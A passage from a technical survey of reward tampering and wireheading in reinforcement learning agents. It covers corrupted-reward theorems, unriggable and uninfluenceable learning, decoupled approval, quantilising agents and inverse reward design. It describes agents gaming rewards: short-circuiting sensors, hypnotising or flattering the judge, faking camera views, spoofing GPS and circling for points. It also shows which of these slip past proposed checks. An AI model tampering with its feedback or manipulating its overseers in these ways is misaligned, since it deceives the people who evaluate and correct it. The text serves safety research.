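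Everitt and Hutter raise this problem for an agent that can always predict what its predictor will learn, but it also arises when the agent is uncertain. If the agent thinks the answer "cake" is 90% likely, asking raises the expected belief to 0.9 and still fails. Asking passes only if the agent's probability for each answer equals the predictor's probability for the corresponding reward function. These will rarely match if the agent understands people better than its predictor does, and a designer would normally want the agent to understand people well.

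In a footnote, Everitt and Hutter suggest comparing the expected belief under a policy with the expected belief under a default policy, instead of with the present belief. If the default policy is to ask, the expected belief under it is 1. Asking then passes, and not asking fails because it leaves the belief at 1/2. The agent has to ask, and it bakes the cake. The suggestion also helps when the answer will arrive anyway, because the answer raises the expected belief equally under every policy. But if the default policy is to do nothing and the principal speaks only when asked, asking still fails.

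An integrated agent does not have this problem. If it is sure that the principal will say "cake" and trusts the principal to be right, it already believes that cake is good. It cannot preserve a convenient doubt by staying silent, so it bakes the cake whether or not it asks.

### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

The corruption test restricts the agent's policies but leaves the learning process unchanged. In a 2020 IJCAI paper, Armstrong and colleagues asked what properties the learning process would need for this restriction to be unnecessary. They gave two answers, one weaker than the other.

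The weaker answer is that the process should be unriggable, the opposite of riggable. Let R̄(h) be the average of the reward functions that the process considers possible after the history h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if

Σ P(h | π) × R̄(h), summed over h,

is the same for every policy π, starting from any point in the agent's history. The corruption test demands something similar of a single policy, whereas an unriggable process has this property under all of them.

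The stronger answer is that the process should be uninfluenceable, so that the environment alone settles which reward function is right, or at least how likely each one is. In symbols, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) for each environment μ such that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over μ.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the agent cannot expect its beliefs about the environment to move in a chosen direction.

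The converse does not hold, as the example of the child whose parents answer independently shows. Whichever parent the child asks, each career has a 1/2 chance, so the process is unriggable.

It is not uninfluenceable, as shown by the environment in which the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", the child is certain that banking is right. This environment is still possible after that answer, so banking must be right in it. But if the child asks the father and hears "doctor", the same reasoning implies that medicine is right in this environment. No fixed fact about the environment can make both true, so the child's choice of parent determines which career is right.

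If the parents agree with each other in every possible environment, the contradiction disappears and the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact. When Armstrong and colleagues tested this version on their grid, the ordinary learner and the counterfactual agent settled on the same policy. Both asked the father, who was closer, and had an expected score of 5.2.

If the process is unriggable, an agent that plans perfectly never accepts a guaranteed loss like the child's. But it can still reverse what it learns, as in the chess example with the coin toss.

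Another of their theorems shows that the formal difference between the two properties is slight. Every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function after every history, though constructing it may require enlarging the set of environments. An agent that plans perfectly behaves identically under both, because its choices depend only on that average. For the parents who answer independently, the original four environments are enough. Write R_B for the banker's reward function and R_D for the doctor's. The construction assigns 3/2 R_B - 1/2 R_D to the environment where both parents would say "banker", 3/2 R_D - 1/2 R_B to the one where both would say "doctor", and the equal mixture 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D to the two where they disagree. A child who hears "banker" from the mother gives probability 1/2 to the first of these reward functions and 1/2 to the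 mixture, which average to R_B.

The child therefore acts like someone discovering a fact about what is right. But the fact concerns reward functions nobody intended, such as one that rewards banking and penalises success as a doctor. A designer who wants protection from manipulation needs the reward function to depend on the right fact, and on one the agent can't influence.

Armstrong and colleagues also give an algebraic way to make any process unriggable, by adding a correction to the reward function after each step to keep the average constant. This can produce equally strange goals. Suppose that one action makes R the reward function for certain, while after another, R and R' are equally likely to be right. If the default policy takes the first action, the average must stay at R. After the second action, evidence for R gives the agent the reward function 3/2 R - 1/2 R', and evidence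 for R' gives it an equal mixture of the two, so it cares about R as much as R' even though it has just learned that R' is right.

Both properties also make it hard to correct the learning process after the agent has started, which designers often want to do. Armstrong and colleagues think that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, since the agent can influence the people. Designers who want an unriggable process therefore have to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as a parent and what counts as asking.

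### What replaced the corruption test

Everitt and colleagues (2021) recommend uninfluenceable learning as one of two general ways to stop an agent from tampering with its reward function. The other is a stationary design, in which the agent scores the future with its current reward function. They describe two forms of uninfluenceable learning, which correspond to the integrated Bayesian agent and the counterfactual agent of 2018. They do not propose the corruption test, the closest descendant of the VRL constraint, as a solution.

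They also replaced the comparison of artificially matched policies with an argument from causal diagrams, in which arrows show which variables can affect which. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if a path of arrows leads from its actions through that variable to its reward. For the integrated agent, which they call a direct learner, the reward depends on the state of the world and the true reward function. The data affect the reward only through the agent's later actions. The agent's only possible reason to influence the data is therefore to make them more informative about the true reward function. By a similar argument, the counterfactual agent's only reason to influence its actual reward function is to learn more about what the default policy would have led to.

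For the direct learner, the argument depends on three assumptions: the data affects the world only through the agent's actions, the true reward function does not affect how the world changes, and the reward does not depend directly on the data. Everitt and colleagues point out that assumptions like these can fail in practice. For example, an agent whose reward function is visible to others might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

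The conclusion also leaves the agent free to seek information in harmful ways. To learn more about a user's preferences, an agent might forcefully interrogate the user. The interrogation would not bias what the agent learns, so neither the diagrams nor the definition of uninfluenceable learning rules it out.

Like VRL, the direct learner depends heavily on its prior and its likelihood. It never observes the true reward, so it cannot learn from experience how the data relate to the reward function, and its designers have to specify this. One proposal is to assume that the user acts approximately rationally, but Everitt and colleagues note that this does not describe data that the agent has tampered with. A direct learner with such a likelihood would not plan to deceive itself, because it would not foresee that a forged answer differs from an honest one, but it would believe any answer it did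 forge. A more careful likelihood can instead lead the agent to dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

The counterfactual agent does not need a specified likelihood if it can learn from experience how users update reward functions. Suppose its default policy on the grid with rocks and diamonds is to go to the user and stay there. Once it has learned how the user makes corrections, it can predict that this policy would have led to a reward function for diamonds, so it collects diamonds. However, it may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the default policy, such as one made after seeing the agent cause unexpected damage.

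Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two approaches. The agent's learning process would be uninfluenceable, but the agent would plan as if nobody would ever change that process, so it would have no reason to resist a change. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function. The agent would then stop planning around what it expected to learn and follow whatever reward function the user gave it. Everitt and colleagues had not tested the combination, and they left the work of turning their designs into practical algorithms for later.

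## Telling corrupted reward from honest reward

An agent that doesn't want to tamper with its reward can still learn the wrong utility function, because a corrupted reward can look identical to an honest one. In 2017, Everitt and colleagues described a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward of 1. The robot would get this reward if the shower were a good place to stand, but also if the shower merely inflated the signal, so both hypotheses fit what it observes.

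In Bayesian updating, each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. Here both hypotheses gave the reward probability 1, so the ratio is 1. If the robot starts with odds of 3 to 1 that the shower is good, its odds after n rewards are

3 × (1/1)ⁿ = 3.

A thousand more rewards would not change the robot's odds of 3 to 1 that the shower's reward is honest. It values the shower at 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75, so it will stay there permanently if the best alternative is baking cakes for 0.6. If it had started with odds of 1 to 3, it would have valued the shower at 0.25 and baked cakes, so its choice depends on the prior. Unlike an ordinary reward maximiser, the robot tries to maximise the true reward and would leave if it learned that the signal was false, but it cannot learn this by staying in the shower.

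### Rewards with any corruption

Everitt and colleagues study the problem in a Markov decision process, the standard model of acting over many steps, which has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each state. They add a corruption function, which turns a state's true reward into the reward the agent observes. Both rewards lie between 0 and 1. The true reward corresponds to the inner reward in VRL and the corruption function to the delusion function, but the agent can now return to the same state many times.

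The model covers more than wireheading. An agent trained on a boat-racing game found that it could score highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, though it lost every race. Everitt and colleagues count this as corruption too, because the score was much higher than the designers would have wanted for circling, even though the agent had not interfered with it.

An agent is judged by its regret, which is the true reward it misses compared with the best policy for someone who knows the environment. Since the agent does not know which environment it is in, the measure is its worst-case regret across all the environments it might face.

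The first theorem in "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" shows that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, no policy can guarantee regret below half of the largest possible. The proof pairs any environment with a mirror image, in which the true reward of each state is 1 minus the original and a different corruption function keeps the observed rewards the same. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both environments. If it collects a true reward of G over t steps in the original, it collects t - G in the mirror image.

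Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy could collect in the original. The most that any policy could collect in the mirror image is t - m. The agent's two regrets are therefore

M - G and (t - m) - (t - G) = G - m.

They add up to M - m, so one of them must be at least half of M - m. Since M - m is the regret of the worst policy, choosing the environment where it is largest gives the theorem.

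The chess agent's swapped sensor is a small example of a mirror image. Candidate u₁ with an intact sensor produces the same reward on every board as candidate u₂ with a swapped sensor. Distrusting the shower doesn't help the house robot, because the reward for cakes might be the false one.

### Rewards with limited corruption

Designers usually know something about where corruption can occur. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that some states are safe, such as when the agent is back in the lab, and that at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. They do not assume that false rewards are close to true ones, because this is false in both the shower and boat examples. They also assume an easy environment, where the agent can reach every state and stay there, and high true rewards are common. For example, at least half of the risky states have a true reward of 1/2 or more.

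A second theorem shows that a Bayesian agent can still do almost as badly as possible with as few as two corrupt states, whether it maximises the observed reward or uses it as evidence about the true reward and maximises that.

Suppose there are ten risky states, with possible rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the agent can move to any state in one step. It visits them all and settles on the state with the highest expected true reward. But the same observations fit an environment where that state is really worth 0.1, the state that looked worst is really worth 1, and the other rewards are honest. In that environment the agent loses 0.9 at every step. With n risky states, the loss per step is 1 - 1/n.

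This result is about the worst case. A Bayesian agent whose prior matches the way corruption arises will do as well as possible on average. But if its prior is wrong, the rewards may never correct it. The second theorem matters for VRL because it applies to agents that use reward as evidence.

### How VRL avoids the theorems

These results don't apply to the CP-VRL agent because Everitt and Hutter assume that the sensor stays intact unless the agent deliberately alters it. In the terms of the 2017 model, q is then 0 for the states the agent visits, so two environments that give the same rewards in those states can't differ in how good the states are.

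The agent also needs an accurate B, honest trusted states, and the true utility function among its candidates.

The shower violates the assumption about the sensor. If a CP-VRL agent enters the shower to clean it and B does not include the short circuit, the agent treats the false reward as exact, as it does after any unforeseen accident. C then assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1 in the shower. If B also learns from experience, it soon does the same, and standing in the shower passes the CP test from then on. This agent becomes certain after a single accident, whereas the robot in the opening example kept its odds of 3 to 1.

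A small set of candidate utility functions could in principle make a false reward detectable. If honest rewards elsewhere have left only candidates under which the shower is worth 0, a reward of 1 there contradicts them all. But the VRL likelihood would then rule out those candidates too. To recognize the reward as false, the agent would need a likelihood that allows for corruption.

### Corruption that reinforces itself

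Everitt and Hutter describe a similar trap in their 2018 report. The agent has a stationary reward function, and its reward predictor is the table of histories and rewards described earlier. One action, a′, corrupts the table by adding entries that assign a reward of 1 to taking a′ again at the next step.

The agent does not plan to take a′ to get these entries, because it scores the future with its current table. But if it takes a′ once by accident, the new table favours taking a′ again, and each repetition adds entries that favour the next one. If honest work earns 0.8 a step and the table does not predict much lower rewards later, the agent may never go back to work.

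This is an indirect incentive, which Everitt and Hutter consider dangerous mainly when the corruption reinforces itself. Otherwise the agent will eventually switch to a policy that doesn't corrupt the data, and people can then correct the predictor. Self-reinforcing corruption can start easily with a plain reward signal, because an accident that raises the reward trains the predictor to rate that accident as good.

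Data about a′ can help if it arrives before the agent tries a′. If the table already lists a reward of 0 for a′, the agent may never take it. If the agent takes it by accident, further entries that assign low rewards to what follows a′ and high rewards to the alternatives may stop the agent from repeating it. But Everitt and Hutter point out that there could always be a more corrupting action that overwrites enough of these entries to start the loop anyway. With a predictor that learns slowly, the agent might have to take that action several times before the loop begins, but the predictor would also respond more slowly to honest corrections.

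### Cross-checking

The protective entries are an example of decoupled feedback, which gives the agent information about situations other than the one it is in. Ordinary reward is not decoupled, because the agent learns the shower's value only while standing in the shower. It therefore gets no evidence from other situations that could expose a false reward there.

In the decoupled version of the 2017 model, an agent in state s receives a report about the reward of a randomly chosen state, which may not be s. Some states may be impossible to observe from s. Corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives the report, so a corrupt state can falsify any report the agent receives there, but not reports about that state that it receives elsewhere.

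Everitt and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two states, each worth 0 or 1, of which at most one is corrupt. The table compares what an agent can conclude from each kind of feedback.

| Feedback | Reports received in state 1 | Reports received in state 2 | Possible true rewards of states 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | state 1 is worth 0 | state 2 is worth 1 | 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1 |
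| Decoupled | state 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | state 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | 0 and 1 |

Ordinary feedback lets the agent rule out only the case in which both reports are false. With decoupled feedback, any mistake would have to appear in both states, so both would have to be corrupt.

A third theorem generalises the example. An agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can receive reports about each one from at least one safe state or from more than 2q states. In the second case, it accepts the reward that most of the reports give. If two states are corrupt (q = 2), five states are enough, because at least three of them give the same honest report. Everitt and colleagues also show that, under these conditions, the average regret per step of a Bayesian agent that maximises true reward falls to zero.

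The theorem guarantees that learning takes a finite time, but not a practical one. Its proof uses an agent that wanders at random and bounds the expected number of steps by

4 × D × |A|^(2D) × |S|³,

where |A| is the number of actions, |S| is the number of states, and D bounds the expected time that the best route takes between any two states. With 4 actions, 10 states and a D of 5, this comes to about 21 billion steps. An agent that explored more sensibly would need far fewer.

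The house robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower. Suppose that answers in the kitchen are right nine times in ten. If the answer is no, the odds that the shower is good change from 3 to 1 to

3 × (0.1/0.9) = 1/3,

or 1 to 3. The robot now values the shower at 0.25 and goes back to baking cakes.

Everitt and colleagues consider stories and supervisor evaluations especially promising sources of decoupled feedback. Stories can describe almost any situation, and the agent can hear them in many places. A supervisor can evaluate situations carefully while the agent is in a safe lab. They think an agent with several kinds of evidence is likely to be safest, and compare it to a person who learns values from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from parents.

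Cross-checking fails when the errors depend on what a report describes instead of where the agent receives it. A supervisor who misjudges showers will do so whether the agent hears the report in the kitchen or the lab, and a collection of stories may have the same bias wherever the agent hears it. The first theorem still applies here, because an agent cannot distinguish a world without corruption from one in which every source is wrong in the same way. The positive results also assume that the agent knows which state it is in and that the corruption function never changes. An agent that built a delusion box around itself could violate both assumptions, and Everitt and colleagues leave this case open.

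### Misreading a human

Human actions provide some cross-checking of reward, but not always enough. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an agent infers a person's preferences from their actions. Researchers disagreed about whether such an agent could wirehead. Some argued that it would have no incentive to corrupt its observations, since it uses them only as evidence. Others thought it was as vulnerable as an ordinary reinforcement learner, because it still observes only a signal that depends on the true reward.

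Everitt and colleagues constructed a counterexample with two states. The agent can always go to either state or stay where it is. It can also wait and let the person act, and the person can then try for state 1 or state 2. Whenever the agent waits in state 2, it sees the person try for state 2, but half the time they end up in state 1. The agent has two explanations for this.

| | Person misread | Person read correctly |
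|---|---|---|
| State the person prefers | 1 | 2 |
| What the person does in state 2 | tries for state 1 | tries for state 2 |
| What the agent sees | tries for state 2 | tries for state 2 |
| Probability of moving to state 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Both explanations predict the same observations, so waiting in state 2 never changes the odds between them. Suppose the agent assigns a prior probability of 1/5 to having misread the person, and the state the person prefers is worth 1 and the other 0. The agent then values state 2 at 0.8 and state 1 at 0.2, so it goes to state 2 and stays. If it has misread the person, it receives a true reward of 0 forever.

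The agent's observations in state 1 are accurate but do not help. The person's choice there has no effect on where they go next, so it is no evidence of which state they prefer. All the evidence comes from state 2, the corrupt state. The learnability theorem would have required a safe source or at least three sources.

The problem would remain even if the agent, like the person, could not choose to move from state 1 to state 2. The environment could carry the agent to state 2 at random, and the agent would still choose to stay there. The example depends on the agent's ability to stay in state 2 and on the lack of evidence in state 1.

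One could also object that a sensory error is an awkward example, because the agent could be misled just as well by a person who acts against their own preferences, or by a simple program that has replaced the person. Those cases have much the same structure, but the sensory error is a stronger example in one way, because the agent fails even though the person is perfectly rational. Such errors are plausible, since small changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it.

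Requiring several sources of evidence before the agent trusts an estimate would help somewhat, but a group of corrupt states with matching errors could take the place of state 2. Everitt and colleagues note that their example is much more elaborate than the ones that defeat ordinary reinforcement learning, so learning from human actions may still be less vulnerable in practice.

### Asking about one action and taking another

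In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues turned decoupled feedback into a training method for neural networks. A supervisor gives an action an approval score that accounts for the action's long-term consequences. The agent therefore does not have to plan ahead, and learns to take the action with the highest approval in its current state.

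In ordinary training, the agent takes an action and learns from the score for that action. In decoupled approval, it draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and learns only from that score.

Suppose that the supervisor gives working a score of 1 and pressing a button a score of -1, but that pressing the button adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. An ordinary learner receives 1 for working and -1 + 10 = 9 for pressing, so it learns to press. Now suppose that a decoupled learner presses the button with probability p. The average scores it receives are

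- 1 + 10p when it asks about working, and
- -1 + 10p when it asks about pressing.

Pressing the button raises the scores of both actions equally, so working always stays 2 points ahead of pressing.

Uesato and colleagues prove this for policy gradients, a common training method that makes actions more likely in proportion to their scores. Let c be the amount that tampering adds, k the action that the agent asks about, and π(k | s) its probability in state s. The expected update contains one extra term because of tampering:

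E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].

Here E is an average and ∇ is the direction in which to change the network's parameters. The average splits into two factors because the agent draws the two actions independently. The second factor is always 0 because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so they cannot all increase together. The average update is therefore the same as with honest scores, although a single update can still be wrong, for example when the agent presses the button and happens to ask about pressing.

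The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score of every action. Without that assumption, corruption can still reinforce itself even when the feedback is decoupled. Suppose the button adds 10 only to the score for pressing, and the agent presses it with probability p. Asking about working then yields 1 on average, while asking about pressing yields -1 + 10p, which is higher once p exceeds 1/5. An agent that presses the button less than a fifth of the time will learn to stop, but one that presses it more often than that will learn to press it even more.

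Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption excludes many realistic kinds of corruption. They also assume that the supervisor understands the environment well enough to judge the long-term consequences of an action. In return, the supervisor does not have to recognise tampering, which can be difficult.

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in REALab, a simulated 3D environment in which feedback passes through registers that are part of the simulated world. The agent can tamper with the feedback by pushing blocks, sometimes without touching them. The approval scores came from a program that judged the task accurately but contained no information about tampering. Agents trained with standard algorithms tampered, while agents trained with decoupled approval avoided tampering and still performed the task well. Uesato and colleagues believed this was the first experimental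 study of tampering incentives in agents with neural network policies.

*REALab* (2020), which introduced the environment, presents it as a unit test, a basic check that a proposed solution should pass. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the simulation allows far fewer kinds of tampering than the real world. Its registers are also less closely tied to the agent's task than human interaction would be, which makes tampering less likely. The approval program is also accurate, whereas a real supervisor might not foresee the consequences of an action.

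### Choosing at random among high rewards

When an agent cannot cross-check its rewards, it can still limit the damage by not insisting on the highest one. Everitt and colleagues study a quantilising agent, which first visits every state, then picks one at random from all those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. If q of the N states above this threshold are corrupt, the agent avoids them with probability 1 - q/N. Its expected true reward per step is then at least

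δ × (1 - q/N).

A lower threshold admits more honest states but also states with lower reward. In an easy environment where at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the best threshold in the analysis is about 0.97, which limits average regret to about 0.06 per step. The Bayesian agents could have regret close to 1 under the same conditions.

Everitt and colleagues compared quantilising agents with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on a small grid. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and between one and four goal tiles showed their true reward of 0.9. The table gives the average true reward per step over 100 runs of a million steps each.

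| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning observed a reward of about 0.92 in each case, because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agents did much better with two or four goal tiles, where choosing evenly among the high-reward tiles would earn 0.6 or 0.72. With one goal tile, choosing evenly would earn 0.45, and all three agents earned less. Their results also varied widely between runs, as expected of agents that settle on a tile at random.

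The method requires honest ways of getting a high reward to outnumber corrupt ones. Everitt and colleagues suggest that this may hold for wireheading, since overriding a sensor may take a very deliberate sequence of actions. But the quantilising agent never finds out which rewards are false, so it learns the true utility function no better than the robot in the shower does.

### A written reward function as evidence

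An agent can also use its doubts about a reward to act more carefully. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats reward as evidence, as VRL does, but the evidence is the reward function a designer writes rather than a signal the agent receives while acting. The designer usually writes this function with particular training situations in mind, so it may assign the wrong rewards in other situations.

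To interpret the written reward function, the agent needs a likelihood, which is the probability that a designer with a given true reward function would have written it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the key assumption that the designer is likely to choose a written function if it leads to behaviour with high true utility in the training environment.

Suppose a robot trains on grass and gravel, and its written reward function gives ice a value of 0 because the designer never thought about ice. One candidate for the true reward function also gives ice 0, but another gives it -10. If the robot used the VRL likelihood, it would take the written 0 as exact and rule out the second candidate. In inverse reward design, the robot considers how well the written function would have worked in training under each candidate. There was no ice in training, so the written function would have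 worked equally well under both, and the odds between them do not change.

The robot in the shower was stuck because its evidence could not change its odds. Here the unchanged odds are useful, because the robot can infer from them that nobody has considered ice. If it plans cautiously, it will go around the ice, though it may also avoid harmless things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use such risk-averse planning, and their experiments suggest that it can reduce harmful side effects and reward hacking.

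The designer chooses the reward function before the agent starts to act, so the agent cannot influence this evidence as it can influence a reward signal. But the method depends on the written function having worked well in training. The score in the boat-racing game did not work well, because it led the agent to circle in the lagoon during training. An agent that assumed the designers had chosen the score because it worked would conclude that they wanted it to circle.

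## Tampering with the goal, the judge and the agent itself

Tampering with the reward sensor is only one way an agent can fail to do what its principal wants. The agent might also come to value the signal for its own sake, influence the judge, falsify its own view of the world, or rewrite its own program. Everitt and Hutter designed the VRL constraint to prevent sensor tampering, but it also covers some of these cases because it compares predicted rewards, regardless of where a distortion arises.

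### A utility function that values the signal

Everitt and Hutter write the utility function behind direct wireheading, which equals the observed reward, as

u_RL(s) = d_s(u*(s)).

A utility agent with this function would alter its sensor. Basing utility on the state of the world is therefore not enough to prevent wireheading, because the sensor is part of the world.

A value learner that includes u_RL among its candidates cannot easily rule it out. Suppose u₁ is the true utility function, with a prior of 0.99, and u_RL has the remaining 0.01. The two functions are equal wherever the sensor is intact, so both correctly predict the rewards observed there, and the odds stay at 99 to 1 however many of these rewards arrive. Where the sensor is altered, u_RL still predicts the observed reward but u₁ may not. Evidence can therefore raise the probability of u_RL but never lower it. Everitt and Hutter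 hope that such functions will have too little prior weight to matter.

Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) describes a close parallel, in which a system learns a physical model of the world and then learns, from examples labelled by people, which situations count as building a bridge. One hypothesis is that a situation counts as building a bridge if people labelled it that way. This hypothesis always fits the labels at least as well as the intended meaning does. More examples cannot rule it out, because people would have to label the same example both positive and negative.

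Demski's tentative remedy is to ask people about examples set in imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything. The equivalent in VRL would be an honest report, received while the sensor is intact, that a lost board is worth -1 even when the sensor is fixed at 1. This decoupled feedback would rule out u_RL, which gives that board 1. People can only judge the system's hypotheses, though, if the system can explain them in terms that people understand.

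### Utility functions that ignore the sensor

Designers could instead exclude u_RL from the start. Everitt and Hutter split each state into the delusion function and an inner state, š, which contains everything else, including the chess board. They call a utility function inner-state-based if it depends only on š. For such a function, the value of an action to a utility agent simplifies:

Σ B(š, d | a) × u(š), summed over š and d, equals Σ B(š | a) × u(š), summed over š.

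The utility function u gives the same value for every delusion d, so the agent gains nothing by altering the sensor. If every candidate utility function is inner-state-based, so is their average, and the result also holds for the CP-VRL agent, which maximises that average among its permitted actions.

The requirement means that designers again have to find the sensor in the agent's representation, which the constraint was meant to avoid.

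Everitt and Hutter therefore also consider utility functions that depend only slightly on the sensor. They prove that if altering the sensor never changes a state's utility by more than ε, the value of every action is within ε of what it would be if the utility function treated every sensor as intact. The agent would thus sacrifice at most ε of utility elsewhere to break an intact sensor.

The convolutional class, which scores every short stretch of the state by the same rule, is meant to keep ε small without anyone having to locate the sensor. In the earlier example, the sensor affected at most 149 of nearly a million scores, so if each score lies between 0 and 1, ε is at most 149. If a happy person occupies 10,000 bits of the representation and adds about 10,000 points, the agent would give up at most about 1.5% of one person's happiness to alter its sensor.

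### Whether the constraint blocks a signal-valuing goal

The constraint gives some protection even if u_RL is a candidate. Losing with the sensor fixed at 1 is CP only if every candidate with positive weight gives the resulting state a utility of 1. The function u_RL does so, but u₁ gives it -1. One such candidate is enough to rule out the action, however small its positive weight.

A tolerant version of the test is less reliable. If designers allow B and C to differ by 0.01, the action passes once the honest rivals together have a weight of 0.01 or less. A prior that favours short descriptions could meet this condition from the start, since "the number on this wire" may be much shorter to write down than a function that captures human happiness.

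An accident can defeat even the strict test. Suppose the sensor jams at 1 during an ordinary loss, B did not predict the fault, and the agent's representation of the state records the fault. The reward of 1 rules out u₁, which assigned -1 to the lost board, and leaves u_RL with a probability of 1. An accurate B then agrees with C in every state, because u_RL is defined as the reward the agent will observe. Every action now passes the test, so the agent is an ordinary reward maximiser again.

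If the candidate utility functions were based on inner states, the same accident would also mislead the agent, but it would leave the agent with a false belief about chess rather than a reason to seek out broken sensors.

### Influencing the judge

The 2016 model defines the true utility of the state as the judge's verdict, so it has no obvious place for an agent that hypnotises the judge into scoring losses as wins. Designers could accept the hypnotised verdict as true, in which case u* assigns 1 to a lost board with a hypnotised judge. Or they could define u* by the verdict of an undisturbed judge and count the hypnosis as part of the delusion function.

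Only the second reading gives any protection. If the candidates score the board and ignore the judge's condition, the constraint applies to a hypnotised judge just as it does to a broken sensor. It would also apply to the earlier hypothetical agent that threatens or replaces Bob, the man who pushes the reward button, as long as the agent can predict how the rewards will change.

The table shows the test applied to a lost board with priors of 2/3 for u₁ and 1/3 for u₂. Under C, the reward is -1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3 in every row.

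| What the agent does to the judge before losing | Probability of -1 under B | Probability of 1 under B | CP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2/3 | 1/3 | yes |
| Hypnotises the judge to score every loss as a win | 0 | 1 | no |
| Flatters the judge, who then forgives half of the losses | 1/3 | 2/3 | no |
| Distracts the judge, who then guesses -1 two times in three | 2/3 | 1/3 | yes |
| Teaches the judge to prefer losses from the next game on | 2/3 | 1/3 | yes |

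Predictable inflation fails the test, whether it is complete or partial. Distracting the judge passes because it leaves the predicted rewards unchanged. The agent gains nothing by doing this, but it will treat the judge's guess as evidence even though the guess contains no information about the board. Teaching the judge passes because the one-step model has no next game for the lesson to affect. A test over many steps could catch it if the agent foresees the effect and the lesson shifts the rewards in a predictable direction.

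The constraint also blocks some influence that designers would welcome, because it compares only the probabilities of rewards and so cannot distinguish a good argument from flattery. Suppose the agent wins under an obscure rule that the judge has forgotten, and C gives this position an even chance of counting as a win. Showing the judge the rulebook would make a reward of 1 certain. B and C would then differ, so the agent may not show it.

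Designers can adopt the first reading by mistake. If they check only the sensor, they might trust a state in which the sensor works perfectly but the agent has already won over the judge. If they derive C from that state, it will include the judge's inflated verdicts, and the constraint will permit more flattery of the same kind.

### The easy and the hard problem of wireheading

Demski distinguishes an easy problem of wireheading from a hard one. In the easy problem, an agent predicts what its reward system will output and tries to make that output large, which gives it a reason to hack the system. Designers can remove this reason by having the agent evaluate its plans with its current system. A plan to replace that system with one that always outputs 1 then gets no credit for the replacement, because the current system scores the plan.

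That solution assumes the present system already represents what people want or can learn it safely. The hard problem is that designers have to define somewhere how much a person likes a plan, and the agent can usually manipulate whatever they use to define it. Everitt later matched the easy problem to tampering with the reward function and the hard problem to feedback tampering, in which the agent corrupts the reward function's training data. VRL falls under the hard problem because its reward is data about an unknown utility function.

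An agent can avoid the hard problem by maximising a person's approval of each action, as in decoupled approval. Demski points out that designers then have to trust the agent's learned model of human approval, and that agents that plan ahead have obvious advantages over those that don't.

### Falsifying the agent's view of the state

Neither of Demski's problems quite covers an agent that feeds false information to its reward function without changing the function itself. The 2016 model excludes this case by giving the agent the true state when it learns. A real agent has only observations, and a false observation can do as much harm as a false reward.

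Suppose that u₁ assigns 1 to a won board and -1 to a lost one, u₂ does the opposite, and u₁ is the true utility function. The agent loses, but its camera shows a won board. The judge correctly gives a reward of -1, and the reward sensor reports it accurately. If the agent believes its camera, it concludes that winning is worth -1, which rules out u₁.

Whether the constraint can detect such tampering depends on what counts as the state. Suppose an agent is already certain of u₁ and plans to lose, show itself a won board and fix its reward at 1. If the state is the board as it will appear, B and C both assign probability 1 to a reward of 1. The plan then satisfies the constraint and has a value of 1, which is more than the value of an honest game that the agent might lose. If the state is the board as the agent now expects it to really be, C assigns probability 1 to a reward of -1, and the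 plan violates the constraint. The constraint therefore protects against a complete illusion only if B and C describe the world behind the observations. Everitt and Hutter do not discuss this case, but they list as an open question whether their framework captures all relevant aspects of wireheading.

The 2021 paper on reward tampering by Everitt and colleagues addresses the problem directly and calls it RF-input (reward function input) tampering. A reward function relies on some relationship between its observations and the features of the world that matter for the task. An agent may vary this relationship within an intended range, for example by turning its head, but it tampers when it goes beyond that range. In one of their hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination and stops driving.

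They also describe a version of their rocks-and-diamonds grid in which the agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it. By visiting a certain tile, the agent can add a fake diamond to its view, which moves with the agent like a picture taped to a camera lens. The reward function counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area, so the agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fakes and then going to the goal area.

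An agent that shares its camera with its reward function has some reason to keep the picture accurate, because it needs the information to plan. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent avoided the delusion box for the same reason. The agent loses this reason if the reward function has a separate camera, since it can then blind that camera and still use its own to plan.

### Rewarding histories or beliefs

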